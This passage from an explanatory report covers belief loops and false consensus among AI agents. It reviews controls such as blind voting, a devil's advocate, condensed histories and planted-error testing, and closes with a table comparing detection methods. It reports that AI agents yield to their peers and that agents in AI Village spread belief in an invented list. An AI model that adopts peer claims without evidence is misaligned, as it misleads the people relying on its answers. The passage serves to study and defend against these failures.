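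### Controls for false consensus

Reid and colleagues recommend *blind voting*, in which each agent answers before it sees any other agent's answer. This can help both to detect a loop and to weaken it, because it records the independent baseline and limits the influence of the earliest speaker. It requires one extra answer per agent and, like any method that uses such a baseline, misses errors that the agents share from the start.

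To reduce shared errors, Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and prompts. For agents that give way to their peers, they list several further controls:

- add a "devil's advocate" that argues against the majority;
- condense the discussion, so that a repeated answer takes up less of what each agent reads;
- ask each agent to reconsider its position;
- shorten the history that agents carry from round to round;
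- vary the order in which agents speak.

The case for each of these methods is incomplete. The AI Village agents came from different companies, but belief in the invented list still spread among them. A devil's advocate adds doubt but no facts, so it may break up correct majorities as well as wrong ones, as the uninformed observers did in the study by Yan and colleagues. A shorter history removes repetition, but it may also remove the original evidence or an early objection.

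Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system by deliberately introducing faults, such as a corrupted result or two tools that contradict each other, and observing whether the agents contain the fault, amplify it or recover. To test for belief loops, a tester could plant a false claim in an isolated copy of the system, remove it after a few rounds and measure how long the agents continue to hold it. This would address a gap that Reid and colleagues point out in current conformity tests, which measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer but not how strongly they resist correction afterwards. However, the tester has to choose which errors to plant, and the copy may lack the outside connections through which a real loop would run.

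### Matching methods to loops

Researchers have applied the branching ratio to records from real markets. Platforms can run randomised tests on live recommenders, though these tests rarely continue through repeated retraining. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of each agent's actions and messages. Such logs make tracing possible, but Li and colleagues' automatic check is still a prototype. Evidence for the remaining methods comes mainly from simulations and experiments.

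| Method | Loop it can detect | What it misses | Use on deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | Fast chains of reactions, as in trading | Whether the price is wrong | Yes, on past market data |
| Withheld groups and random exposure | Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations | Slow effects, if the test is short | Yes, but seldom over the full loop |
| Corrections to recommender logs | The same | Items the system never showed | On data from real platforms; Krauth's version only in simulations |
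| Martingale test | Beliefs that grow stronger without new evidence | Errors that have stopped changing | No, only in experiments |
| Provenance tracing | Double counting through messages, files and notes | Forged or missing records, and roots that share an error | Logging yes, automatic checks no |
| Reproduction number | False claims that multiply during discussion | Claims the checker gets wrong | No, only in experiments |
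| Blind voting | Agreement that arises from the exchange | Errors the agents share from the start | Recommended for deployed systems, with evidence mainly from experiments |
| Planted errors | False claims that outlast their source | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant | Recommended as a test before deployment |
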